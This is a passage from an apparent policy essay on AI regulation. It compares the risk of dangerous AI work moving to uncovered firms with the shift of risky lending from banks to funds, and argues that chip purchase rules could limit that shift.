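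If work moved to firms that the rule doesn't cover, the consequences would be more serious in AI than in lending. When risky loans move from a bank to an investment fund, the fund's investors take the first losses and the bank is better protected. But if dangerous AI research moves to an unsupervised company, a catastrophe could still harm the supervised companies and everyone else.

Suppose that before a rule takes effect, the companies it will cover create a 10 percent chance of disaster and the others create 2 percent. The rule cuts the covered companies' share to 4 percentage points, but some of their work moves to the others, whose share rises to 5. The total falls from 12 percent to 9, so the rule still helps. If the other companies are much more careless and their share rises to 9 points, the total is 13 percent and the rule has made things worse. Kim and colleagues' finding that nonbanks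 did not lend more carelessly than banks is mildly reassuring, but lenders outside the rule still had their own money to lose, while a careless AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

Work on the most capable models is also harder to move than a loan. A private equity firm can replace a bank's money with a fund's in a few weeks, but a company training a leading model needs huge numbers of chips and large data centers, which governments can find and few companies can afford. Nvidia makes most of the chips, so a rule on who may buy them could restrict even companies that no evaluator visits. Much of the enforcement would then depend on Nvidia's chief executive, the only one in this group who thinks no new laws are necessary.
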